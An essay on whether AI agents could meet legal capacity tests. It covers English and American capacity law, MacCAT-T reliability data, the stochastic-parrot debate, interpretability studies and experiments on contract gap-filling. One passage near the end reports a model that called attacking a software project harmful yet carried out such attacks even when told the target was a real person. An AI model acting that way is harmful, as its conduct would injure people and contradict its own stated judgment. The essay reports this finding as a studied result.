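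American criminal courts apply a similar test to defendants. In *Dusky v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court held that a defendant is fit to stand trial only if he can consult his lawyer sensibly and has "a rational as well as factual understanding" of the proceedings. Knowing the time and place and remembering some events is not enough. A defendant who can name the judge, the prosecutor and the charge has factual understanding. If he also believes that the judge is an actor hired by his neighbours, he lacks rational understanding, and remembering more about courtroom procedure would not change that.

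To be able to make a decision under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate their decision by some means. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. Someone who can't do all four lacks capacity under the Act only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Judges still use older common-law tests for wills and for contracts that someone has already signed. The Law Commission published proposals on wills on 16 May 2025, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Modernising wills*. Withers' *Modernising wills*, another law firm's summary, reports that the Act's test would replace the one in *Banks*.

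### How assessors look for understanding

A confused patient can seem to understand by saying yes. NHS England's *Advice on how to undertake the 2-stage test for mental capacity* (2025) therefore tells assessors to ask open questions and have people explain the information themselves. Assessors should first identify the details that matter for the decision and present them in plain language, with pictures or written notes if those help.

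Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi turned this kind of interview into a scored test, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, which they introduced in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). They tested 40 patients recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 similar people without mental illness. The patients did worse on average, but many did as well as the comparison group, so the diagnosis alone was a poor guide to how well a patient would do.

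The interviewer describes the patient's condition and the recommended treatment, then asks questions that test four abilities. The version used in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* takes 15 to 20 minutes. Understanding means grasping the information about the illness and the treatment. Appreciation means accepting that the information applies to oneself. Reasoning means comparing the options, anticipating how each would affect daily life, and making a choice that follows from one's own explanation. The fourth ability is expressing a choice clearly. Each answer earns two points if it is adequate, one if it is partly sufficient, and none if it is inadequate. There is no overall total and no pass mark, so the clinician still has to decide whether the patient has capacity.

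The difference between understanding and appreciation is easiest to see when someone has one without the other. A man with diabetes may correctly explain that people can lose a foot to an untreated ulcer, but say that his own foot is safe because the hospital has mixed up his results with a stranger's. He would score well on understanding and badly on appreciation. Depression can have the same effect, as when a patient knows that a drug helps most people but is certain that nothing could help her. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes an early study of 92 people in hospital with depression. Twenty-two had an impairment in at least one ability, and half of those had trouble with appreciation.

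Raters who use the tool agree closely. In the original study, three raters scored 40 people, and the University of Western Ontario's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* reports near-perfect agreement on most of the abilities. Three psychiatrists who scored 39 in-patients with *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* agreed even more closely. *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric inpatients* describes a harder test at the Maudsley Hospital in London, where two researchers separately interviewed the same 55 patients up to a week apart. In both columns of agreement figures below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, though the studies used different statistics.

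| Ability | Points available | Agreement in the original 1997 study | Agreement between separate interviews in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0–6 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Appreciation | 0–4 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning | 0–8 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Expressing a choice | 0–2 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

The two London interviewers agreed on whether a patient had capacity overall in 91% of cases, or 0.82 on the same scale. Doctors agree much less without a structured tool. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024) had five doctors from different specialties use their own methods to interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia, and the doctors' ratings varied greatly.

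Two raters can give an answer the same mark without either knowing whether it reflects understanding, so their agreement does not show that they are accurate. The London researchers said that they could not check whether their judgments were right, because there is no gold standard for capacity. When they reviewed the difficult cases, they found that some raters took a few sensible answers as proof of preserved reasoning, while others treated any real inconsistency as disqualifying. They also suspected a bias towards finding capacity in patients who agreed to treatment, which would bring in the outcome approach that the Act tries to exclude.

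### An AI agent considers a lease

Suppose a legislature allows AI systems to rent property with their own funds and tells assessors to apply the four elements of the English capacity test. An agent that runs an online shop is considering a storage unit, which it expects to need for six months. A 12-month lease costs £900 a month, or £10,800 in all, and a tenant who leaves early owes a penalty of two months' rent, or £1,800. The landlord also offers the unit on a monthly basis at £1,050 a month, with no penalty for leaving.

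To test understanding, the assessor asks the agent to explain the lease and say what would happen if the shop closed after five months. It replies that it would owe £4,500 in rent and the £1,800 penalty, £6,300 altogether, and would have to give up the unit. This would be a good answer from a human tenant, because it works out a consequence that the lease does not spell out. But it does not prove that the agent grasps what owing is. Language models learn from text full of leases and advice about leases, and the man in Searle's Chinese room could give the same answer without understanding it. Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections to other ideas. If they are right, an agent that could work out what follows from a debt in many unfamiliar cases would understand much of what "owe" means, though one correct answer is weak evidence that this agent could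 do so.

Retention seems trivial by comparison, since the Act requires people to hold the information only long enough to decide, and the agent gives the same figures half an hour later. A chatbot usually receives the earlier conversation again with each new message, so its answer is more like reading from notes than remembering, but a person may use notes too. It is harder to know whether the same agent will still exist in month nine, when the rent falls due. A tenant who forgets her lease next week is still the same person and still the tenant, but the firm running the agent might start a fresh copy every morning, run several at once, or replace the underlying model. *Mens ReAI?*, a Future of Citizenship blog post that applies *Dusky* to AI, argues that a system whose copies are separate, and whose persona can drift within one conversation, may lack the coherent beliefs that rationality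 requires. A public register could settle which fund pays the rent, but it could not make the system's beliefs coherent.

The assessor then asks which offer the agent prefers and why. The agent prefers to rent by the month, because it calculates that six months would cost £6,300 that way and £7,200 under the lease, including the penalty. This answer would satisfy the requirement to use or weigh the information. But a plausible explanation may have had no influence on the choice, so a careful assessor would change the facts. If the agent switches to the lease when told it needs the unit for eleven months, it is using the figures, because paying by the month would then cost £11,550, more than all twelve months of the lease.

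Even then, the agent may treat the £1,800 as it would in a sum about somebody else's lease. This is the gap between understanding and appreciation. The Act has no separate element for appreciation, so English assessors must consider it under understanding or weighing. If the agent would have to stop trading when its money ran out, and it acted to prevent that, a functionalist could say it appreciated the penalty as its own. Someone who thinks appreciation requires having something to lose would ask whether closing the shop was bad for the agent in any way.

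Finally, the agent has to communicate its decision. It writes that it will take the unit by the month, which is enough for the Act. This does not prove that the agent has settled on anything, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and might have written something else. If the assessor asked it twenty times, nineteen matching answers would look like a decision, while a twelve-to-eight split would look more like chance. People waver too, and the results of the two London interviews agreed least on the ability to express a choice. But a clinician who sees a patient waver can ask the same person again the next day, whereas an assessor who repeats the question to a language model may not be asking the same agent.

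### Why the answers prove more about a person

Nearly every adult who can explain a debt has borrowed things, had to give them back, and gone without something because the money was already spent. They also have the same kind of brain as the assessor, and doctors know a fair amount about how illness disturbs it. An AI system can produce the same explanation without any such experience. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an AI system's output can look knowledgeable or well reasoned when the mechanism behind it does not support the conclusion people would draw about a human being.

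The London study shows how much assessors rely on background knowledge. Four specialists judged the patients' capacity from typed transcripts, which is roughly the evidence that Turing's questioner has. Their agreement with the interviewer averaged 0.60. They then judged a second set of transcripts, this time with a summary of about 200 words on each patient's admission, psychiatric history and risk of harm, and agreement rose to 0.84. Practice may have helped, but the researchers thought the extra information was the more likely reason. Psychiatrists have experience interpreting patients' histories, but nobody yet has comparable experience of which facts about an AI system's training should change how its answers are interpreted.

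The law also presumes that people have capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires this presumption until someone establishes that a person lacks capacity. American courts likewise presume mental soundness and put the burden of proof on whoever challenges it, as Maine's highest court noted in *Bragdon v. Drew*. Solum reversed this burden for AI systems.

Some invented figures show how much the assessor's starting estimate matters. Suppose 95% of adults understand leases like this one, and an interview passes 95% of those who understand and 20% of those who don't. An adult who passes then has about a 99% chance of understanding. Now suppose an assessor gives a new kind of system only a 10% chance of understanding. If the interview's pass rates were the same for such systems, a pass would raise that chance to about 35%. But a system trained on human explanations might pass 90% of the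 time without understanding anything, and a pass would then raise the chance from 10% to less than 11%. A functionalist would object to the 90% figure, because on that view a system that handles enough varied questions correctly does understand.

Clinicians use these tests to find out whether an illness or injury has taken away an ability that adults normally have. The tests were never meant to admit new kinds of agent. If the English Act did cover machines, then, absurdly, a program that understood nothing but worked exactly as its makers intended could not lack capacity, because it would have no impairment of the mind or brain.

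A defender of AI capacity can reply that this shows only that the law needs new tests. Assessors of AI systems could use leases with strange terms that no training text contained, change one fact at a time, and repeat the interview across separate copies. They could also look inside the system. *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?* (Levy, 2014) defends the equivalent for human brains against two legal scholars, Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson, who hold that behaviour is the proper measure of mental states and that brain science can only supply evidence about them. Levy answers that no kind of evidence has permanent priority. Memory research showed that people can feel certain of a false memory, and in such cases a brain process might become a better criterion of remembering than what they say or do. Levy was not writing about machines, but his argument does not seem to depend on neurons.

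The reply is right that the failings of the present tests do not show that AI systems lack understanding. A new test would still be difficult to calibrate. The MacArthur researchers could compare patients with healthy adults, whom everyone accepts as generally able to decide about treatment. Researchers have no AI system that everyone accepts as understanding a lease, and they do not agree about which systems clearly do not. Tests for people also lack a gold standard, but the law resolves doubt by presuming capacity. That presumption is justified because a wrong finding of incapacity takes away someone's control over their own life. Unless an AI system has a life of its own to control, a legislature could reasonably leave it without capacity until the tests improve.

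### The UN committee's objection

In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejected ability tests, as well as the status and outcome approaches. The comment interprets a treaty article that guarantees disabled people equal legal capacity. In a passage quoted in Ruck Keene's *5 Myths about Mental Capacity* (2025), the Committee objected that an ability test "presumes to be able to accurately assess the inner-workings of the human mind" and then denies a core right to anyone who fails. It also argued that mental capacity depends on social and political circumstances and on the professions that assess it, and so is not an objective, natural phenomenon. The Committee wanted states to support people in making their own decisions and to stop appointing others to decide for them.

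It also complained that states apply such tests in a discriminatory way. The English Act is open to this charge, since a careless buyer with no impairment can ignore every consequence of a lease and keep her capacity, while a man with a brain injury who reasons no worse may lose his. Ruck Keene, an English barrister, nevertheless puts the claim that mental capacity is an invalid concept first on his list of myths. The London results partly support both sides, because assessors with a good method are far from arbitrary but cannot show that they are measuring what goes on in anyone's mind.

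If the Committee is right, the understanding standard loses its best legal support, because the law would have to stop making people prove their understanding. This would not help the competence standard much, because the Committee wants everyone to have legal capacity without proving any ability, including competence. Its reason is that they are human beings with equal rights, which does not apply to machines. The Committee's doubt about measurement does apply to them, though. If specialists cannot reliably assess how a human mind works, they are even less able to assess a language model, and an understanding standard for AI might be impossible to apply fairly even if it were correct in principle.

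### Understanding without visible competence

Brain-scan studies have found patients who understand but can't show it, the opposite of what people fear from AI. Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 54 patients with severe brain injuries whom doctors had classed as vegetative or minimally conscious. The researchers scanned the patients while asking them to imagine either playing tennis or walking around a familiar place, tasks that activate different parts of the brain in healthy volunteers. Five patients produced the right patterns on request, and two of the five showed no voluntary behaviour when doctors re-examined them at the bedside. One man then used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He got five out of six right and gave no readable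 answer to the sixth. Nobody managed to communicate with him outside the scanner.

Bodien and colleagues (2024) did something similar on a larger scale in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, testing 353 adults at six centres with brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp, or both. Of the 241 who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity. But only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who did respond visibly also showed a response in their brain activity, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

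A competence standard based only on outward behaviour would misjudge those 60 patients. The English Act might exclude them too. Its official *Explanatory Notes* say that people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, probably can understand, retain and use information. Those who can't communicate at all still count as unable to decide. The Act therefore requires some outward behaviour as well as understanding, for the practical reason that nobody can carry out a decision that hasn't been communicated to them.

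These findings prove that a person can understand without visible competence, but they do not show that an AI system can be competent without understanding. They do support Levy's view that internal evidence can overturn a conclusion based on behaviour. Yet the patients heard an instruction and carried it out, and the scanner let researchers see them do it. A supporter of the competence standard could fairly count that as competence. The researchers could interpret the signals only because healthy volunteers with the same kind of brain had done the same tasks and could confirm what they were imagining, and no such volunteers exist for a language model.

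A response to commands also would not establish legal capacity. The Act accepts any means of communication, so a locked-in patient who can blink for yes or no counts as able to communicate, and a patient who answers through a scanner might too. An assessor would still have to find out, through yes-or-no questions, whether the patient could weigh the decision. The man who confirmed his father's name had answered five questions, none of which required him to make a choice.

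## The "stochastic parrot" objection and the evidence from current models

Some researchers see no need to test a language model for understanding, because they think the way it learns already rules it out. The linguists Bender and Koller made the best-known argument for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where they wrote that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". By form they meant the part of language that people can see or hear, such as letters on a screen. By meaning they meant the relation between that form and what a speaker is trying to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

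### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict each castaway's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well. When the remaining castaway sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply passably with the sort of praise it has often overheard. But when the castaway reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

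Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the idea its nickname in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Most of the paper concerns the energy that large models use, the prejudices in their training text, and the risk that readers will trust fluent nonsense. A short passage on meaning describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training text, based on how likely they are to occur together.

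Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expected the lack of meaning to show in performance once a situation was unfamiliar enough. A current chatbot gives sensible advice about the bear. This doesn't refute them, since human writing is full of advice about bears and the octopus had heard only two people chatting. But it does separate two claims that the story combines, either of which could be true without the other. One is that a model contains only patterns in text, and the other is that its lack of understanding will show in what it does.

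In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, Bender still treats chatbots as machines for producing synthetic text, to which readers supply the meaning. Her argument has changed less than developers' training methods have. In 2020, "form alone" was a fair description of how developers built the leading language models. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from data that went beyond form, such as reading-comprehension exercises, which mark how a question relates to a passage. Developers now go much further, training models on images, on people's ratings of answers, and on tasks in which a computer checks whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. Models also use tools, so a purchasing agent that places an order may receive a message from the bank that the payment has failed.

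A defender can reply that ratings and bank messages are only more symbols, as Searle said about the robot's camera. But the bank's message arrives because the account is empty, and an agent that ignores it will not get its flour. So the premise about form alone no longer fits the systems that anyone would propose for legal capacity. These systems may still not have learned what their words mean. *Contractual Deepfakes* (Mik 2026) acknowledges the later training but still calls language models a sophisticated form of autocomplete, and holds that understanding words requires a body. This is a version of the symbol-grounding argument, and no amount of extra training on a computer would answer it.

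### What researchers have found inside

If a language model were only a store of word patterns, it would work by counting. It would complete "The best pet is a" with "dog" or "cat" depending on which had followed those words more often. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reply that the task of predicting the next word reveals little about how a model performs it. A student who has to predict the next line of an answer key might memorise the key or learn the subject. To find out which a model has done, the paper draws on mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what computations a network carries out.

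The classic experiment uses the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A single move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model only on such lists, without showing it a board or the rules. It still produced legal moves nearly all the time, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had kept out of its training. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

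The researchers tested whether the model kept track of the board by training a second program, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the activity inside the network. Their best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a much simpler probe also works if it is trained to classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This weakens the objection that a powerful enough probe might reconstruct the board itself from information that merely implied it.

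Both teams also changed the model's internal record of the board, for instance by switching a disc from black to white. The model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Li compares the model to a crow outside a window that overhears a game and starts calling out legal moves. Someone finds seeds on the crow's perch, laid out like the board, and rearranges them. The crow's next call fits the new arrangement, which makes it hard to maintain that the crow is only repeating sounds.

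This is strong evidence against the claim that next-word training can produce only surface statistics. In 2025 other researchers found very similar representations in larger and more recent models trained on the same game. But Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information, and Beckmann and Queloz compare the model to the laboratory fruit fly. Even in this simple setting, the model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were good enough by then.

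Commercial models provide a different kind of evidence. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore helped produce the answers. The researchers also identified millions of other patterns, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

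An expert witness could look for a similar pattern for debt. It should respond to unpaid rent in English, a loan in Chinese and a photograph of a final demand, but only weakly to talk about money in general. The expert could then suppress the pattern and see whether the agent stopped setting money aside for its rent. If it did, that would be better evidence than the agent's explanation of its lease, because it would show what the agent's decisions depend on.

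The finding that comes closest to showing a model grasp a principle involves clock arithmetic. On a clock, nine plus five makes two, because the count starts again after twelve. Nanda and colleagues trained a very small model on such sums, using a clock with 113 numbers. At first it memorised the sums it had seen and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle and add the angles, so any total above 112 wrapped around. For 55 plus 71, it turned 126 steps around the circle and landed on 13. A single circle also gave high scores to numbers near the right answer, so the model combined five circles turning at different speeds. Only the right answer scored well on all five.

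### What such findings leave open

Large models run many mechanisms of very different quality in parallel. To add 36 and 59, one of Anthropic's models combined a rough estimate of the total with separate routes for the final digits. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix", in which other mechanisms can override a good one. Researchers studying logical arguments found a circuit (a small part of the network devoted to one job) that correctly followed the form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to content often overrode it. A model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. People have a similar bias, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding their shortcuts.

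Memorised material and general methods seem to be partly separate inside a model. In 2025 Merullo and colleagues removed the components that matter for only a few inputs. The models then lost much of their ability to recite text word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but kept most of their ability to reason logically. So only some of what a model does is close to what Bender describes.

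A court cannot tell from an agent's good behaviour, however broad, which of these mechanisms produced it. An expert who had found in the laboratory that the agent had an excellent mechanism for handling debts also could not assume that the agent was using it when it signed the lease.

The philosophical dispute also remains unresolved. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in grasping how things are connected, and conclude that models have structures that serve a similar function. A functionalist can treat this as evidence of some kind of understanding. Searle could answer that he might move the crow's seeds by rule and call out the right squares without knowing that there was a game. Looking inside a model can refute the claim that it contains only word counts without settling whether a working representation of the board amounts to knowing what Othello is.

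### Conversation, mathematics and hidden contract terms

Bender and Koller's other claim is about conduct. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's game with judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. The result shows that judges can't reliably detect a lack of understanding in a short chat, but Bender and Koller had already granted that their octopus could manage that.

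Mathematics is a harder test. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions two related achievements: progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formal version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written, so "haphazardly" is the wrong word for what these systems do. But a computer can check a formal proof only because the proof's validity depends on form alone, so Searle could accept the proofs and still say that the machine had no idea what a prime number was.

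Contracts involve the world outside the text, because their words record a deal that particular people made. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman used three real contracts: a rapper's tour booking, an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm, and a tea company's order for bottles. They hid one negotiated term in each, described a dispute that the term would settle, and asked readers to choose the outcome from four options. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time and the 48 lawyers and judges 59%, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of that size. Six language models, tested repeatedly, averaged 88%.

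In the rapper's case, the rapper has an accident and cancels the show, but the booking agency still wants its commission. The hidden term gives the agency its commission whatever the reason for the cancellation, unless the agency's own gross negligence caused it. Only 32% of the public got this right, compared with more than 90% for the leading models.

Arbel and Hoffman then tried to find out why the models succeeded. When they withheld the contract and gave only its title, the models' accuracy fell to 68%. The models were just as accurate without the text of the law firm and bottle contracts, because general expectations about such contracts were enough. For the rapper's booking contract, they did barely better than chance. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote all three contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from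 general expectations and one-third from the language of the particular contract. An octopus that had listened to enough commercial messages might form those general expectations, but using the language of a particular contract requires some response to what its parties had agreed.

A larger test with 119 recent contracts gave almost the same overall result, 87%. The models were right 94% of the time when the hidden term followed the usual commercial or legal rule, but only about 60% of the time when it reversed that rule. They did best on promissory notes, at 98%, and much worse on clauses in which one side agrees to cover the other's losses, at 61%. All six models missed the same five contracts, one of which let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without asking the licensor. Arbel and Hoffman point out that even 60% is better than any human group managed. That comparison is unfair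 to the humans, who read only the three original contracts, and nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the unusual terms.

The manufacturer had made more bottles because the tea company forecast that it would need them, but the tea company no longer wanted them. Under the hidden term, the manufacturer could charge for them at either current prices or the price of the raw materials plus storage. In 84 runs the models correctly said that the tea company had to pay, but none of those runs identified the right price, and 81 chose the ordinary price in the first section of the contract. People did far better on this question.

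The contract price was a reasonable guess, so the mistake doesn't prove that the models failed to understand the deal. But models from different companies made the same guess nearly every time. If fifty lawyers read the same clause, those who misread it will usually do so in different ways, and some will read it correctly. If most businesses used a handful of models to make their contracts, a single misreading could affect thousands of deals at once.

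Mik predicts roughly this weakness. A document can look like a contract, and even be enforceable, without suiting the parties' deal, and a system that generates probable words will tend to produce common clauses whatever the parties need. The parties can't test a contract by running it before they sign, as they could with computer code, so the mismatch may stay hidden until there is a dispute. The results for unusual terms support this worry, but not Mik's stronger claim that language models have "no sense of context", because the models' answers changed when the surrounding contract changed. Mik also concedes that many people sign documents they found on the internet and never read. The law doesn't treat those people as lacking capacity, so drafting an unsuitable contract can't by itself be a sign of incapacity.

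Arbel and Hoffman also note a limit to their method. It works because the terms of a human bargain depend on one another, so a model can infer a missing term from the visible ones. If AI agents come to write contracts for each other, a model might fill the gaps just as accurately, but it would no longer be recovering what any human had intended. High accuracy would then be evidence of how such systems write, but not of whether anyone had agreed.

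### Failures that people would not expect

An examiner can test a person's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such questions are valid tests of a model only if its misunderstandings follow the same patterns as people's. If they don't, a model may pass the test without understanding the concept. The title refers to Potemkin villages, the false fronts said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

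In the researchers' best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and acknowledged this when asked. To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. They were then asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

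| Task | How often the models were wrong after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Saying whether something is an example of the concept (guessing would be wrong half the time) | about 28% |
| Producing an example that meets set conditions | 40% |
| Editing something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

The researchers also asked models to produce an example and later, in a separate conversation, to judge it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. The newer o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason in steps, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time. However, it did worse than GPT-4o on a broader test in which models marked their own answers.

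These figures call for some caution because Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define a concept misuse it. They relied on examples of errors that they thought no one who understood the concept would make. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The argument about exam questions does not depend on the rates, though. It applies directly to the agent in the lease interview, whose explanation of what it would owe was a kind of definition. A human tenant who could explain the penalty would almost certainly recognise one in a differently worded lease, but an assessor would have to check whether an AI system could do the same.

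Adding a few more questions may not be enough. Mancoridis and colleagues required a model to give several correct classifications, as well as the definition, before they credited it with a concept. Models that passed this stricter test did only slightly better on further questions.

A small study of newer models found a related weakness. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked them to work out the law of motion from observations of an invented world in which force equals mass times velocity, so that an object stops as soon as nobody is pushing it. In five trials each, Claude succeeded three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Gemini once. GPT-5.5 found the right rules every time, but in three trials it set them out as a redundant, disorganised list, which is a failure of presentation more than of comprehension. Gemini's failures are more revealing,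 because in four trials it fell back on the familiar law, in which force equals mass times acceleration, although the observations contradicted it.

Fifteen trials are too few to give reliable rates, but Gemini's error resembles the errors over unusual contract terms, because in both cases a model applied a familiar rule despite the evidence against it. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish using principles learned in training from finding a new principle on the spot, and they think models have more trouble finding new ones. Most commercial contracts call for principles learned in training, but a contract with one peculiar clause, on which a great deal of money depends, may require a new one.

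### Slips and contradictions

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants. When the researchers required consistent success across variants and repeated tries, the same five models averaged 86%.

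Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the fall from 97% to 86%. A system that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. A careful person who makes occasional slips would show a similar drop, so the fall does little to show a shaky grasp. The researchers also deliberately looked for weak spots, choosing questions partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to fail them.

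Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which has little to do with legal capacity. A blind woman can sign a lease even though she can't count the steaming mugs. Failures on text and symbols matter more for a system that trades through written messages, and the models improved much more on those tasks than on visual ones when they had longer to reason.

Occasional mistakes still matter to anyone doing business with such a system. The purchasing agent in Hoffman's example made 12,000 deals in a weekend. If 3% of them contained a mistake, 360 deals would be faulty. Models also differ widely. Among a dozen that Kelly and colleagues compared, the weakest met the consistency requirement only 19% of the time. If a legislature ever granted legal capacity based on test results, it would have to grant it to particular models and test again whenever a developer replaced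 one.

Contradictions between what a system says and what it does are more troubling than slips. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often said, when asked separately, that attacking a software project would be harmful. Yet the institute found that the model attacked no less often when told the target was a real, unconnected person. People also do things they know to be wrong, so this doesn't prove the model failed to grasp what "harmful" means. But the contradiction resembles the gap between understanding and appreciation, and an assessor who only asked questions would have missed it.

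### What a competence test could catch

Tests of what models do revealed all these failures. People could see that a word didn't rhyme or that the price was wrong without a theory of meaning. As with the flour contract, gaps that show in conduct are a reason to make the competence test harder.

The evidence suggests what a harder test would involve. Assessors would have the agent use a concept many times instead of defining it once. They would concentrate on unusual deals, since a model can do well on ordinary ones from general expectations alone. They would check what the agent did with its money as well as what it said about it. To be 95% confident that an agent errs in fewer than one case in a hundred, assessors would need about 300 varied cases in a row without an error. For fewer than one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000. A court could not put a person through that many cases,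 but software could complete them in an afternoon.

Under a test like this, a court would not have to decide whether the model was a stochastic parrot. A system that did as well as the ones in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment might pass for standard promissory notes. It would fail for contracts that reverse the usual rules, because it would get the answers wrong. A supporter of the understanding standard would reach the same result for a different reason.

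A gap that has not yet shown is a harder problem, because even 3,000 cases cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. The small model trained on clock arithmetic first memorised its sums and later learned a method. Both versions scored close to 100% on the sums it had practised, so an examiner who used only those sums could not have told them apart. On any other sum, the first version was useless and the second was nearly always right.

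So even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to look inside a system, because how it produces good results affects how far anyone can rely on it in new situations. Solum mainly considered how knowledge of a machine's inner processes might defeat its claim. Such knowledge could also support the claim, if experts found general methods where a sceptic expected memorised answers. The support would be incomplete, since a large model may have a good method and not use it. Experts would have to both test behaviour and examine the mechanism, since each would cover some of what the other missed.

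Suppose a future system passes every such test for years, and experts find sound general methods inside it whenever they look. Bender could still say that its words mean nothing to it, and she might be right. But she would no longer be warning a buyer about a risk, because the buyer would have better grounds for relying on the system than on most human suppliers. The only objection left to the flour contract would be one of principle, that nobody had undertaken anything, and no further experiment on the machine could settle it.
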